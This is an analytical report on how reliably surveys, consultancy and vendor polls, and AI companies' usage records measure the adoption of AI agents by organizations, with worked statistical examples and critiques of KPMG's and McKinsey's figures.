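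Comparing workers' and managers' answers gives a better reason to think that managers miss a lot of use. In late 2025, 41 percent of workers used generative AI. Firms whose executives reported using large language models had 54 percent of employment. If all the workers who used generative AI were at those firms, about three-quarters of the firms' staff would be users. The New York Fed's median, from nine months later, is far lower, at 17 percent. The populations differ, and a median barely reflects the largest employers, but managers probably overlook or discount much of what their staff do with chatbots.

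EIG points out that people can use specialized software without realizing it contains AI, so they report in good faith that they use none. One lender told the Dallas Fed that much of its AI came through vendors and that employees were only beginning to notice it. Such errors lower the figures from surveys of workers as well as firms.

### Pressure to seem up to date

Allen suggests that executives may exaggerate their firms' AI use because investors and customers expect it, and notes that the pressure has probably changed direction. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, companies worried mainly about security, and executives may have been embarrassed to admit using AI.

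Executives in the four-country study are more optimistic about productivity than employees are. American executives expected AI to raise sales per worker by 2.3 percent over three years, while American employees expected 0.9 percent. But executives may know of plans that employees do not, and about nine in ten of them reported that AI had not yet affected productivity at all. If they were trying to make their companies look modern to the Federal Reserve, they would presumably have claimed some gains already. Social pressure could still raise the reported rate of use, since it is easier to tick a box than to make up a productivity gain, but nobody has measured by how much.

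### What each figure can be used for

Allen recommends a different survey for each purpose, and the table extends those recommendations to the newer results.

| Result | Suitable use | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Census: 18% of firms, end of 2025 | Share of US businesses that knowingly use AI | Misses use that the respondent does not know about or recognize |
| *Microstructure*: 32%, weighted by employment | Share of employment in such businesses | Says nothing about how many of their workers use AI |
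| Bick and colleagues: 41% of workers, November 2025 | Share of workers using generative AI for their jobs | Paid panel; includes very light use |
| Gallup: 53% of employees, August 2026 | Share of employees using any AI at work | Includes people who use it a few times a year; 32% use it a few times a week and 16% daily |
| Yotzov and colleagues: 78% for the US, weighted by employment | Upper limit on the share of workers who could have access to AI through their employer | Easily mistaken for a share of firms |
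| New York Fed: 61% of service firms, August 2026 | Growth in one region, and how few workers account for the use | Not a national estimate |

Even the organizations that produce the figures sometimes confuse the units. Gallup's page reports that 49 percent of employees work for an organization that has integrated AI, then describes this as "49% of U.S. organizations". Gallup's data don't support the claim about organizations, which would put the share at about twice the Census survey's figure for firms.

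None of these surveys measures the use of agents. The four-country study's list of technologies doesn't include them, and neither Gallup nor the New York Fed reports a question about them. The Real-Time Population Survey asks whether people use generative AI to help with their tasks, but doesn't distinguish agents from chatbots. The Dallas Fed's results mention agents only because one professional services firm, counted in the tables simply as using AI, volunteered that it had deployed an agent for customer support and that its developers used two coding agents.

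The most relevant figure for agents is probably the 54 percent of US employment in firms using large language models, a rough upper limit on the share in firms with agents in November 2025.

### Why agents would be harder to count

Most of these distortions would probably be larger in a survey about agents. Weighting matters more when large firms adopt a technology at much higher rates than small ones. That seems likely for agents, which often need access to a company's internal systems and staff who can set them up. Suppose 1 percent of firms with fewer than 50 employees used agents, 3 percent of those with 50 to 99, 6 percent of those with 100 to 249, and 20 percent of those with 250 or more. With the same weights as before, 1.3 percent of firms would use agents, but those firms would account for 12.3 percent of employment. The second figure is more than nine times the first, whereas for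 AI in general the two differ by a factor of about 1.5.

Mistaken answers also distort a survey more when the thing being counted is rare. Suppose one in twenty firms without agents wrongly reports having them, perhaps because it mistakes an office script or a customer service chatbot for an agent. The survey would then show 43 percent of firms using agents if the true share were 40 percent, and 6.9 percent if it were 2 percent. In the second case, most of the firms answering yes would be wrong. Asking firms to choose from a list of technologies could make this worse, because people may tick a term they only half recognize.

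The choice of respondent would also matter more for agents, because managers are less likely to know about one team's agent than about a chatbot that half the office uses. The team would report its agent in a survey of workers. But surveys of both managers and workers could miss an agent that sorts incoming invoices overnight, if the finance director considers it part of the accounting software and no employee considers it a tool they use.

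## How far can consultancy and vendor polls be trusted?

Consultancies and software vendors are the main pollsters that ask organizations about AI agents by name. Their polls are fairly good evidence of which way large companies are moving, but they cannot show what share of all firms uses agents, because most respondents work for firms that already use AI. The most detailed results come from McKinsey's yearly survey and KPMG's quarterly poll. Both companies sell advice on adopting AI.

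### McKinsey's 2026 survey

McKinsey ran its latest survey online from May 4 to June 8, 2026, and got answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries. Of the 595 who worked for organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said their organization was scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Another 33 percent reported pilots or experiments, and 27 percent reported no use of agents. Among the 1,035 respondents from smaller organizations, 22 percent reported scaling, almost the same as the year before, and 41 percent reported no use.

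An organization counts towards the 40 percent if it is scaling agents in any one of eleven business functions. No more than 12 percent of all respondents reported scaling in any single function, with the highest rates in IT, knowledge management and software engineering. The rates for the eleven functions add up to 84 percent, and about 29 percent of respondents reported scaling somewhere, so their organizations were scaling agents in about three functions on average. A typical large company in the 40 percent therefore probably has no agents at scale in most of its functions.

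The rise from 27 to 40 percent is too large to be sampling error. If McKinsey had about as many large-firm respondents in 2025 as in 2026, the standard error of the change would be about 2.7 percentage points, and the rise is nearly five times that. The figures for single industries are much less certain because they come from fewer people, only 44 for insurers, for example.

### Who answers

Tinkoff and colleagues describe the respondents but not how McKinsey recruited them. At least 552 of the 1,719 had also completed the 2025 survey, so McKinsey evidently goes back to many of the same people. Nothing suggests that it drew them at random from a list of companies. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's share of world GDP, which stops a country with many keen respondents from dominating the results but doesn't correct for keen respondents within a country.

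Suppose 20 percent of companies have agents, and managers at those companies are twice as likely as others to answer a survey about AI. About 33 percent of respondents would then come from companies with agents, however large the sample.

McKinsey's respondents are more likely than most employees to use AI, and they are also more senior. At least 87 percent of them use AI in their own jobs, whereas Gallup found that 53 percent of US employees did so at least a few times a year. Of the 1,490 AI users whose rank McKinsey published, 44 percent were C-level executives (chief executives, finance chiefs and so on) and 28 percent were other executives or senior managers. Rank affects how people describe AI. Among middle managers and junior staff, 47 percent reported that AI had a negative effect on their own work, such as stress or mental fatigue, compared with 31 percent of executives and senior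 managers.

McKinsey counts individual respondents, several of whom may work for the same company. The survey is open to people at all levels, and McKinsey mentions no limit of one answer per organization. If six managers at one bank replied, the bank would count six times. Such repeats would also make the results less precise than they look. If the 595 large-firm respondents came from only 200 companies, and colleagues always agreed, the standard error of the 40 percent figure would be 3.5 points instead of 2.0. The rise since 2025 would still be hard to attribute to chance.

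The pressure to seem up to date may inflate executives' answers about agents, as it may their answers about AI in general. In KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), 78 percent of the business leaders said pressure to demonstrate value to investors or their board was a critical influence on their AI strategy. An executive who has promised the board a program of AI agents has a reason to describe it as deployed when it is only half-finished.

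### What happens when the base changes

McKinsey put its questions about agents only to the 1,521 respondents whose organizations regularly used AI in at least one function. It then "rebased" the results to the full sample by counting the other 198 respondents as having no agents. If 45 percent of the 1,521 reported scaling agents, for instance, the rebased figure would be about 40 percent.

Rebasing a rate from AI users to all respondents is good practice, because the rate among AI users is always at least as high as the rate among everyone. But 88 percent of McKinsey's full sample uses AI, compared with 25 percent of US firms in the Census Bureau's survey. The rebased figure therefore describes McKinsey's respondents but is still weak evidence about firms in general.

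Some polls exclude firms that don't use AI and never convert their results to a share of all firms. For example, a software vendor might poll managers at companies that already use AI and find that 52 percent report having agents. The share of all firms with agents would then be 52 percent multiplied by the share of firms that use AI, assuming that the respondents' companies are typical of firms that use AI and that firms without AI have no agents.

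| Population | Firms using AI | Firms with agents, if 52% of AI users have them |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey's respondents, 2026 | 88% | 46% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees, average to early October 2026 | 40.7% | 21% |
| All US firms, early November 2026 | 25.0% | 13% |
| UK businesses with five or more employees, early 2025 | 16% | 8% |

Even the lower results are probably too high. Many of the AI-using firms in the Census survey are tiny. A two-person design studio that drafts emails with a chatbot is much less likely to have an agent than the companies vendors usually poll.

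It is sometimes unclear which respondents a poll's percentages describe. KPMG's report for the third quarter of 2025 puts "functional deployment" of agents at 95 percent in technology or IT and 89 percent in operations, yet only 42 percent of the organizations had deployed any agents. The 95 percent must describe a narrower group or include pilots. If it describes only the organizations that had deployed agents, it amounts to about 40 percent of the sample.

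### KPMG's series as a test of reliability

KPMG has polled US business leaders about agents every quarter, always drawing them from organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue. If the poll were reliable, its results should change at a plausible pace.

| Quarter | Deploying agents | Piloting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 11% | 65% |
| Q2 2025 | 33% | 57% |
| Q3 2025 | 42% | 55% |
| Q4 2025 | 26% | 62% |
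| Q1 2026 | 54% | 30% |
| Q2 2026 | 53% | 35% |

In the October Fortune article *From 'fear factor' to 'cognitive fatigue'*, Lichtenberg (2025) described the rise to 42 percent as a period of "hyper-growth", but the figure fell to 26 percent the next quarter.

KPMG polled 130 leaders in each of those two quarters. For two independent random samples of that size, the standard error of the difference is

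√(0.42 × 0.58 / 130 + 0.26 × 0.74 / 130) = 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points.

The 16-point fall is about 2.8 times the standard error. If the true rate had not changed, a difference this large in either direction would occur only about six times in a thousand. That probability rises to perhaps three in a hundred after accounting for the choice of the most unusual of five quarterly changes, but chance is still a poor explanation.

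A real fall is also hard to believe. Nearly two in five of the companies with agents would have had to withdraw them within about three months, and deployment would then have had to more than double in the next quarter. The way KPMG measured deployment, or the kind of people it polled, must have changed.

In *AI at Scale* (2026), the press release that announced the fall, KPMG argued that the 26 percent figure did not reflect what it was seeing at leading companies, which had moved beyond first deployments and were preparing to run larger systems of agents. Steve Chase, KPMG's head of AI, added that leaders had adopted "more sophisticated definitions of what constitutes a true agent". If he is right, as he may well be, the series partly tracks what executives mean by "agent", and the earlier rise to 42 percent is as doubtful as the fall.

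A stricter definition would not explain why other answers changed just as abruptly. In the fourth-quarter edition of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), 76 percent of leaders agreed that new companies built around AI were beginning to take market share, up from 14 percent a quarter earlier. In the same edition, 46 percent reported slight resistance to agents among their employees. One quarter later, only 5 percent reported any resistance, though employee attitudes do not usually change that fast across corporate America.

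Changes in the sample seem a more likely explanation. In early 2026, the US poll became part of a new global survey and its sample grew to 237. The size of the fourth-quarter sample is also uncertain, because the release describes 130 leaders while its data tables total 305 responses. The extra responses may come from the separate industry surveys that KPMG (2026) introduced that February. If the 26 percent came from 305 people, the standard error of the fall would be smaller, at 5.0 points, and chance would be an even less likely explanation.

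The mix of industries would matter in such a small poll. In KPMG's industry surveys for the first quarter of 2026, 80 percent of technology companies had deployed agents, compared with 47 percent of banks. If 80 percent of technology companies and 45 percent of all others had deployed agents, raising technology's share of the sample from 10 to 30 percent would increase the overall rate by 7 points. That is substantial but much too small to explain the rise from 26 to 54 percent.

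One of the industry surveys shows a second reversal. Among asset managers and private equity firms, deployment rose from 24 to 39 percent in early 2026, then fell to 19 percent the next quarter. Each of the last two quarters had 100 respondents, so the fall is about 3.2 standard errors. KPMG's *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) reports the 19 percent without mentioning the earlier 39 percent.

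This is a mild form of selective publication, in which a publisher emphasizes the results that make the best story. A clearer case is KPMG's *Investment and AI Agent Deployment Surge as Execution Becomes the Differentiator* (2026), which announced the 54 percent. It describes a rise from 12 to 33 to 54 percent and leaves out the 42 and 26 percent results. It also dates the 33 percent to the second quarter of 2024, whereas KPMG's own 2025 report puts it in the second quarter of 2025. Someone who read only that release would see two years of smooth growth. KPMG did disclose the fall when it happened, which not every publisher would do. Its older reports make the omission easy to check, but when a vendor publishes a single poll, readers can't tell what it left out.

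### Different things called deployment

Polls also produce different results because they count different stages of use, often under the same name.

| Poll | Who answered | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinkoff and colleagues (McKinsey), May–June 2026 | 595 people at all levels, in organizations with at least $1 billion in revenue | At least scaling agents in one or more functions | 40% |
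| KPMG, US, April–May 2026 | 204 executives and business leaders, same minimum revenue | Scaling agents across functions, orchestrating several, or developing multi-agent systems | 53% |
| KPMG, global, early 2026 | 2,110 executives and business leaders in 20 countries, 75% of them from companies with over $1 billion in revenue | Deploying and scaling agents, or orchestrating several | 59% |
| KPMG, US asset managers and private equity, May–June 2026 | 100 executives and senior business leaders | Deploying agents | 19% |

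McKinsey's poll and KPMG's US poll covered companies of similar size at almost the same time, so they can be checked against each other. The 53 percent in the second-quarter edition of KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026) combines three answers: 29 percent were scaling agents across multiple functions, 18 percent were orchestrating several agents across workflows, and 6 percent were developing or implementing multi-agent systems. Some of that last group may have nothing in live use yet. Excluding the whole group leaves 47 percent, which is reasonably close to McKinsey's 40 percent, given that McKinsey polled companies worldwide and KPMG polled only those in the US.

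The two polls differ much more on early use of agents. In KPMG's poll, 88 percent of organizations were at least piloting agents, while in McKinsey's only 73 percent of large organizations were even experimenting with them. KPMG's poll probably attracts more executives interested in agents, or counts more early work as a pilot.

KPMG's figures for a single quarter don't fit together well either. In the first-quarter edition of its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), 9 percent of US organizations were orchestrating several agents. KPMG's *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) reports 27 percent worldwide for the same quarter, although a quarter of the global sample came from companies with revenue of $1 billion or less, where agents should be rarer. The gap seems more likely to come from respondents understanding "orchestrating" differently, or from KPMG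 recruiting them differently, than from companies abroad being ahead. The first-quarter edition also puts the share of organizations "scaling/deploying" agents at 40 percent, while the next edition gives 33 percent for "scaling" in the same quarter.

Looser wording produces higher numbers. AI Spectrum India's *KPMG Global Tech Report 2026* says that 88 percent of respondents to another KPMG survey were already "investing in agentic AI". That could include companies that had hired a consultant to explain agents but had not deployed any.

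News reports can loosen the wording further. Blake (2026), in *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey*, reports that 62 percent of large US companies were "deploying or developing" agents in the third quarter of 2026. The article's headline shortens this to "now deploying", which misdescribes companies that are still building their first agent.

### Chatbots relabelled as agents

Vendors have a commercial reason to call their products agents, and their customers tend to adopt the name. Suppose a supplier renames its customer service chatbot a "service agent" without changing what it does. A manager who truthfully answered no to a question about agents last year may answer yes this year. If one company in ten used that product and had no other agents, the renaming alone could raise the measured rate by 10 percentage points.

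In contrast, stricter definitions, which KPMG thinks its respondents have adopted, lower the reported use of agents. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so a trend in answers about "agents" could be too steep or too flat. McKinsey reduces the problem by defining agents in the question and asking about chatbots separately. Even so, a respondent who knows only the product's name may not be able to apply the definition.

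Early enthusiasm for agents makes poll answers about deployment less informative. CIO Dive quotes Anushree Verma, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that most agent projects are early experiments or proofs of concept that are "mostly driven by hype and are often ...". Executives may well report such projects as pilots, or even as deployments.

### What the polls are good for

Despite these problems, the polls supply information that official statistics lack. McKinsey's results separate experiments from scaling, one business function from another, and coding agents from other kinds. For example, 31 percent of respondents from large organizations reported scaling coding agents. The results also cover the consequences of using agents. Thirty-two percent of respondents whose organizations use AI reported deciding against buying at least one software product or feature because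 they could build it with coding agents, and about one in ten reported that costs had limited their use of agents.

The polls' focus on large companies makes them less useful for estimating the share of all firms that use agents, but more useful for estimating how many people work near agents or how many agents will need supervision. Large firms employ more than half of US workers, so a few thousand large companies matter more to those estimates than millions of small ones. Official surveys rarely show the largest companies separately, whereas McKinsey has nearly 600 respondents from organizations with revenue of at least $1 billion.

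As with the official surveys, the trend in these polls is more trustworthy than the level, provided that the same kinds of companies keep answering. McKinsey checked this for its questions about staff cuts by comparing the full results with those of the 552 people who answered in both years, and found the same pattern. A similar check on the agent questions would show whether the rise from 27 to 40 percent happened within the same companies or came partly from new respondents.

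Two of McKinsey's findings make deliberate exaggeration less likely, because a consultancy trying to sell AI projects would be unlikely to choose to report them. Scaling of agents had stalled at 22 percent among smaller organizations, and the share of respondents attributing any operating profit to AI was no higher than a year before. Relabelling chatbots as agents also does not easily explain the difference between large and small organizations, since vendors sell renamed chatbots to both.

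Survey answers about the present deserve more trust than answers about plans. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32 percent of respondents at organizations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce over the following year. In 2026, only 14 percent reported that it had done so. A poll that combines companies "using or planning to use" agents may mostly measure intentions.

The rise in scaling at large organizations between 2025 and 2026 is the most credible result in these polls, because the sample was fairly large, scaling was defined, and the comparison covers a full year. KPMG's quarterly figures support the claim that many large American companies have moved beyond pilots, but even a change of 15 or 20 percentage points between two quarters may be an artifact of the poll.

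## What do AI companies' usage records show?

Usage records show that agents generate a large and fast-growing share of the text some organizations get from AI, and that a small minority of users accounts for most of it. They cannot show how many organizations use agents, because each AI company sees only its own customers. Their main advantage over polls is that they don't depend on people's memory or on how people interpret a question.

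### What a company can log

A provider such as OpenAI records each organization's plan, subscription date and sometimes its users' job titles. It also logs who was active and when, how many messages they sent, which tools the model called, how many output tokens it generated and how long an agent ran. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) turned such logs from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large workplaces, into a table with one row per organization per week. They recorded weeks with no activity as zeros, so organizations that pay for the product but don't use it stay in the data.

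Companies can't tell from the logs alone what the work was about, so they have a language model sort the messages. Chatterji and colleagues used a classifier to assign each message to one of 60 tasks, and no researcher read individual customers' messages. For the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) had Claude answer set questions about anonymized transcripts, such as whether the user was working or studying. Anthropic also withholds topics that involve too few people or conversations, and has Claude check that the summaries don't identify anyone.

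These rules protect customers but make the classifiers' mistakes harder to find. Johnston and colleagues sorted Codex users into developers, other knowledge workers and personal users, and checked the results against the job titles of a small sample of employees. The classifier labelled over 90 percent of engineers as developers and over 90 percent of sales staff as other knowledge workers. That is reassuring, but engineers and salespeople are easier to classify than, for example, a product manager who sometimes edits code.

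### A sixth of the users, most of the tokens

The Codex study is the most detailed published account of agent use inside organizations. The number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold between January 1 and June 1, 2026, and grew fastest among non-developers. Johnston and colleagues compared people on personal plans, people on the Business and Enterprise plans that organizations buy, and OpenAI's own staff. The percentages below cover the 28 days to about June 11 and include only people who used ChatGPT or Codex in that time.

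| Group | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal plans | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organizational plans | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

In organizations, about one active user in six used Codex, yet Codex generated nearly two-thirds of the tokens. The average Codex user therefore got eight to ten times as many tokens from Codex as the average ChatGPT user got from ChatGPT. (The exact ratio depends on how many people used both.)

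Neither percentage describes a whole workforce. If a firm has 1,000 employees and 400 of them used either product in the past four weeks, 17.3 percent of active users is 69 people, or 7 percent of staff.

Agents may not do nearly two-thirds of the work people give to AI, even though Codex accounts for that share of output tokens. Suppose a typical job takes ten times as many output tokens on Codex as on ChatGPT. Out of every 100 tokens, Codex's 63.3 would then cover as many jobs as 6.3 tokens on ChatGPT. ChatGPT has the other 36.7, so Codex would handle only about 15 percent of jobs. Codex's jobs might well be larger, but nobody has measured by how much.

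Among engineers, a few heavy users make the two measures differ widely. Codex generated 26.8 percent of output tokens for the average engineer with an organizational account, but 88.3 percent of the tokens of all those engineers combined. The study gets the first figure by averaging the engineers' individual percentages, so every engineer counts equally. For the second, it adds up everyone's tokens before calculating the percentage, so an engineer who generates a hundred times as many tokens as another counts a hundred times as much.

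A hypothetical team of ten engineers would produce nearly the same numbers. Seven use only ChatGPT and get 10,000 tokens each in a month. The other three get 300,000 tokens each, with 95 percent of those tokens coming from Codex.

- Average engineer: (7 × 0 + 3 × 95) / 10 = 28.5 percent
- Whole team: 855,000 / 970,000 = 88 percent

Most of this team never opened Codex, although nearly nine-tenths of its AI output came from there.

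The gap is even wider among legal staff. Codex generated 1.9 percent of the average legal user's tokens, but 17.6 percent of all legal users' tokens combined. A few lawyers seem to have started giving Codex substantial work while their colleagues kept using ChatGPT. These figures by occupation come only from firms with good job-title records, and those firms may be better organized than most.

### Depth of use outside and inside OpenAI

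Most organizational users of Codex still ran one agent at a time. In the week before June 11, 67.4 percent never had two turns overlap for 30 seconds or more, and most of the rest never had more than two running at once. At OpenAI, only 10.7 percent of users ran only one agent at a time, and 28.6 percent ran at least five together at some point.

Organizational users were also less likely than Codex users at OpenAI to have made delegation routine. In the week ending June 11, about 30 percent of organizational users used a "skill", a stored set of instructions for a recurring task, compared with 96 percent of Codex users at OpenAI.

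Requests seem to be getting larger, though the evidence comes from personal plans. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long each request would take an experienced person. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1 to 25.6 percent. Part of that rise could come from people sending more requests. If one request in 200 is that large, the chance of sending at least one in a month is 5 percent for someone who sends ten requests and 26 percent for someone who sends sixty.

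In January 2026, Codex already accounted for more than half of AI use among OpenAI's engineers, while legal and recruiting staff hardly used it. In these departments, Codex's share of output tokens reached about 20 percent by early April and roughly 75 percent within another month.

OpenAI's experience is better evidence that non-technical staff can switch within weeks than that staff at other organizations will. Johnston and colleagues report that OpenAI in the second half of 2025 looked quite similar to its organizational customers in mid-2026, but they also warn that OpenAI is not representative. Its staff have no usage limits, know the product unusually well, and received training during a company-wide push to adopt it.

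Anthropic's internal figures show a similar pattern to OpenAI's, but the two are hard to compare. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents in interactive use there worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. That equals 48 agent hours per employee in an eight-hour day. At OpenAI on June 11, the median employee had Codex turns running for 2.5 hours, and only about the heaviest 1 percent of users reached 71 hours on an average day.

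Two months of growth explain some of the difference. A few employees with dozens of agents can also raise the average a lot while barely changing the median. The two companies may also count hours differently, since OpenAI leaves out any gap of more than 30 minutes between an agent's responses.

### ChatGPT Enterprise: mostly not agents

Chatterji and colleagues track organizations over a longer period, using accounts opened between January 2024 and March 2026. Output tokens from ChatGPT Enterprise customers rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted the product by June 2025, they rose about fourfold. The total therefore grew by six times its June level, and the earlier adopters contributed about three of those six. New customers contributed the other half of the growth.

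Growth sped up in early 2026 among all customers at once, whether they had joined recently or two years before. According to the study, this implies that something affected customers in general, beyond the usual growth as a firm learns to use a new product. Either more useful features or a model that writes longer answers could have this effect.

The customers tend to be larger than other firms and to spend more on research. Among US public companies in 2024, the median adopter had 2,934 employees and the median non-adopter 424. Median spending on research and development was $113.1 million for adopters and $9.9 million for non-adopters. Size explains much of that gap, but even after the study adjusted for size and industry, firms that had invested more in research per employee were more likely to adopt. Among adopters, larger firms had fewer active users per employee, so a big company's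 subscription is a poor guide to how many of its staff use the product.

Within the average firm, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11 percent of weekly users. Early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same firm, while executives sent fewer. The executives who answer most polls about this technology are therefore among its lighter users.

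Hardly any of this is evidence about agents. The token count includes Codex, but Chatterji and colleagues note that ChatGPT and related non-agentic tools generated the overwhelming majority of output during their study period, and that non-Codex output drove most of the growth. People mainly used the product for writing, technical questions, messages and summaries. The study therefore does not show that enterprise use of AI agents rose sevenfold.

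This seems to conflict with the Codex study, in which Codex generated 63.3 percent of organizational tokens. At least part of the difference is due to timing, since one study ends in March 2026 and the other in June. Codex use grew very quickly between those months, and its share of the average engineer's tokens had quintupled since the start of the year. The Codex study also includes the Business plan, whose customers may include more small software firms. Nobody has published the monthly figures needed to tell how much each factor contributes.

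### Microsoft, Anthropic and Databricks

Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) says that the number of active agents in Microsoft 365, the company's office software, grew 15-fold in the year to March 2026, and 18-fold in large enterprises. It gives no starting number, so the total could have risen from 10,000 to 150,000 or from 1 million to 15 million.

Microsoft's threshold for an active agent is also low. An agent counts if somebody used it on at least one day in the past 28, or if it completed at least one run by itself. An agent that one employee opens once a month to answer questions about a project's documents counts the same as one that processes every invoice for a finance department. If twenty employees each build their own version of the document agent, the total rises by twenty. The 15-fold rise is good evidence that people are building many more agents, but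 weak evidence about how much work those agents do.

The report also classifies about 105,000 conversations with Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant, from one week in February 2026. Of these, 49 percent supported cognitive work such as analysis and problem-solving. This figure describes chat, not agents, and readers could easily confuse the two because the report gives figures for both.

Anthropic's latest Economic Index (June 2026) shows why older measures of use, such as message counts, fail for agents. In Claude's chat product and Cowork, its agent for office tasks, the median conversation that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of messages. In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the median session that produces one contains a single human prompt. If somebody moved this task to Claude Code, a message count would therefore show a thirteenfold fall in use, even though the task was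 the same. The index does not estimate how many organizations use agents, and it mixes work with personal use, which makes up about 35 percent of conversations even on weekdays.

People delegate more to Claude in Claude Code than in chat, even on the same tasks. A classifier rated how much Claude decided by itself on a scale from 1 to 5, and Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than chat conversations. About two-thirds of that gap came from people delegating more on the same tasks, and the rest came from different kinds of output. Among conversations that used the same Claude model, Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points, so the product probably affects how much people delegate. The comparison understates the difference between chatbots and agents, because Anthropic groups Cowork, which is also an agent, with ordinary chat.

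The June index also shows that tokens are an uneven measure of work. Conversations that build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth of the median. Counting tokens therefore gives one app about the same weight as fifteen explanations.

Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) draws on records from more than 20,000 organizations that use the company's data platform. Its best-known result is that the use of multi-agent systems grew by 327 percent from July to October 2025. The figure is for Supervisor Agent, a tool for coordinating several agents, which Databricks launched that July. It therefore covers the tool's first four months, when almost any successful product grows quickly.

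The report also finds that AI agents created 80 percent of databases on Neon, a database service that Databricks owns, in October 2025, up from 0.1 percent two years earlier. Agents also created 97 percent of Neon's "branches", which are temporary copies for testing. Such counts give more weight to customers that create more databases. If 100 developers each create one database by hand and an app-building service has its agent create 400, agents account for 80 percent of the databases, though only one of the 101 customers uses an agent.

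The report's estimate that 19 percent of organizations have deployed agents, mostly to a limited extent, comes from a report by MIT Technology Review Insights, not from Databricks' usage records. SiliconANGLE's *Databricks reports finds surge in AI agent adoption despite governance bottlenecks* (2026) changed it to 19 percent of "audited organizations" with agents "at scale", which makes the estimate sound like a measurement. The article correctly warns that Databricks' own data cannot be generalized to all enterprises.

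### How the records mislead

All these companies see only how their own products are used. A firm that replaces ChatGPT with a rival's agent looks to OpenAI like one losing interest in AI. An engineer who switches to Codex after a year with another company's coding agent looks like a new user of agents. When customers often switch, use of one provider's products can grow much faster or slower than use of agents in general.

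Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that some of their "non-adopters", which are public companies without a ChatGPT Enterprise account, may use other companies' AI or reach ChatGPT in other ways. They removed firms known to have bought a different OpenAI product, but they could not remove customers of rivals. If those customers are also large and research-intensive, the true difference between firms that use AI and firms that don't is bigger than the study found. That would strengthen the conclusion about which firms adopt AI, but it would not help estimate how many do.

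Software that monitors employees' computers can track the use of several AI providers' tools at once. *Adoption Telemetry* cites data from ActivTrak, a monitoring software company, showing that 57 percent of AI users spend less than 1 percent of their working hours in AI tools. That fits the pattern of a few heavy users and many light ones. But time spent in a tool is a poor measure of agent use, since someone can start a long job in a minute and do something else while it runs. Employers that monitor their staff this closely may also be unusual.

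Token counts can grow without any growth in the work delegated. If a shop's new model writes 6,000 tokens to settle a refund where the old one wrote 2,000, the shop's token count triples while the number of refunds stays the same. The most dramatic figures in the Codex study are token counts. Between November 2025 and June 2026, monthly output tokens rose 13-fold for the median legal employee at OpenAI and more than 50-fold for the median researcher. This doesn't mean that OpenAI's lawyers got 13 times as much done. Johnston and colleagues attribute such growth to several causes, including the move from chat to agents and more intensive use of agents afterwards, but they don't measure how much each contributed.

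A comparison within one period, such as Codex's 63.3 percent, avoids some of this problem because a wordier model may write more in both products. It still favours agents because they generate many tokens in intermediate steps that no one reads.

Companies also choose what to publish. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) points out that Anthropic has an interest in portraying its technology as revolutionary, to attract users and investors. OpenAI, Microsoft and Databricks have the same interest. The main growth figures in this section are fivefold, sevenfold, 15-fold and 327 percent, and the companies give no starting number for any of them. Chatterji and colleagues explain that they used only a random sample of their public-company accounts to avoid revealing commercially sensitive information. That is a legitimate reason, but withholding this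 information leaves outsiders unable to tell whether rapid growth is happening in a large market or a tiny one.

The researchers' ties to the companies also matter. Four people from OpenAI reviewed the Codex study, and the academics who co-wrote the two OpenAI studies worked as paid contractors for the company, as both papers disclose. Selective publication seems a bigger concern than false numbers, because the papers also report unflattering results, such as that fewer than 1 percent of personal users had tried Codex in the past four weeks.

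Outsiders can rarely check AI companies' usage records. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) acknowledges that a handful of AI companies hold most data on real use, and that their published analyses often answer the companies' own questions. As a partial remedy, Anthropic let three outside research institutions design their own studies of Claude's usage data in spring 2026, and later released the aggregate results. The institutions chose the questions and did their own analysis, but Anthropic collected the data, so they still had to trust its logs and classifiers. An independent check on agent use would need a similar arrangement at several companies, with the same definition of an agent at each.

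Despite these problems, the records are better than surveys at showing how use is distributed among a product's customers. The gap between users and tokens in the Codex study is too wide for any plausible logging error to explain, and a survey that asks firms whether they "use agents" could not have found it.

### When nobody starts the agent

An organization could avoid several of these biases by analyzing its own logs. It knows which employees have access, can combine records from different suppliers, and has no sales motive. *Adoption Telemetry*, by a consultant at PolyWise Partners, proposes a method for doing this. The method starts with a list of everyone who has access, so that people who never use the tool are counted, and places each person in one of five stages.

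| Stage | Proposed test |
|---|---|
| Notice | Has access but no recorded use |
| Attempt | Has used the tool at least once |
| Navigate | Active in at least three different weeks |
| Transform | Active in at least six weeks, with at least 60% of sessions multi-step and at least 55% of tasks successful |
| Embed | Meets the Transform test and has been active in at least 90% of weeks since first use |

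The method is mainly meant to distinguish regular use from deep use. In a test with simulated employees, at least 98 percent of each of two groups reached regular use, so the groups would look equally successful in an ordinary count of active users. But 25 percent of one group reached the last two stages, compared with none of the other. The method reports results only for groups, partly because scoring individuals would make it a surveillance tool.

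That test shows only that software can calculate the stages. According to the paper, its simulated problems and its thresholds were developed together, so the method found the patterns it was designed to find. Nobody has yet checked the thresholds against results in real companies.

A deeper problem for measuring agents is that the paper assumes a person starts each interaction. According to the paper, this holds for chatbots and, with some changes it outlines, for agents that a person starts and reviews, but not for agents that run on a schedule or in response to an event.

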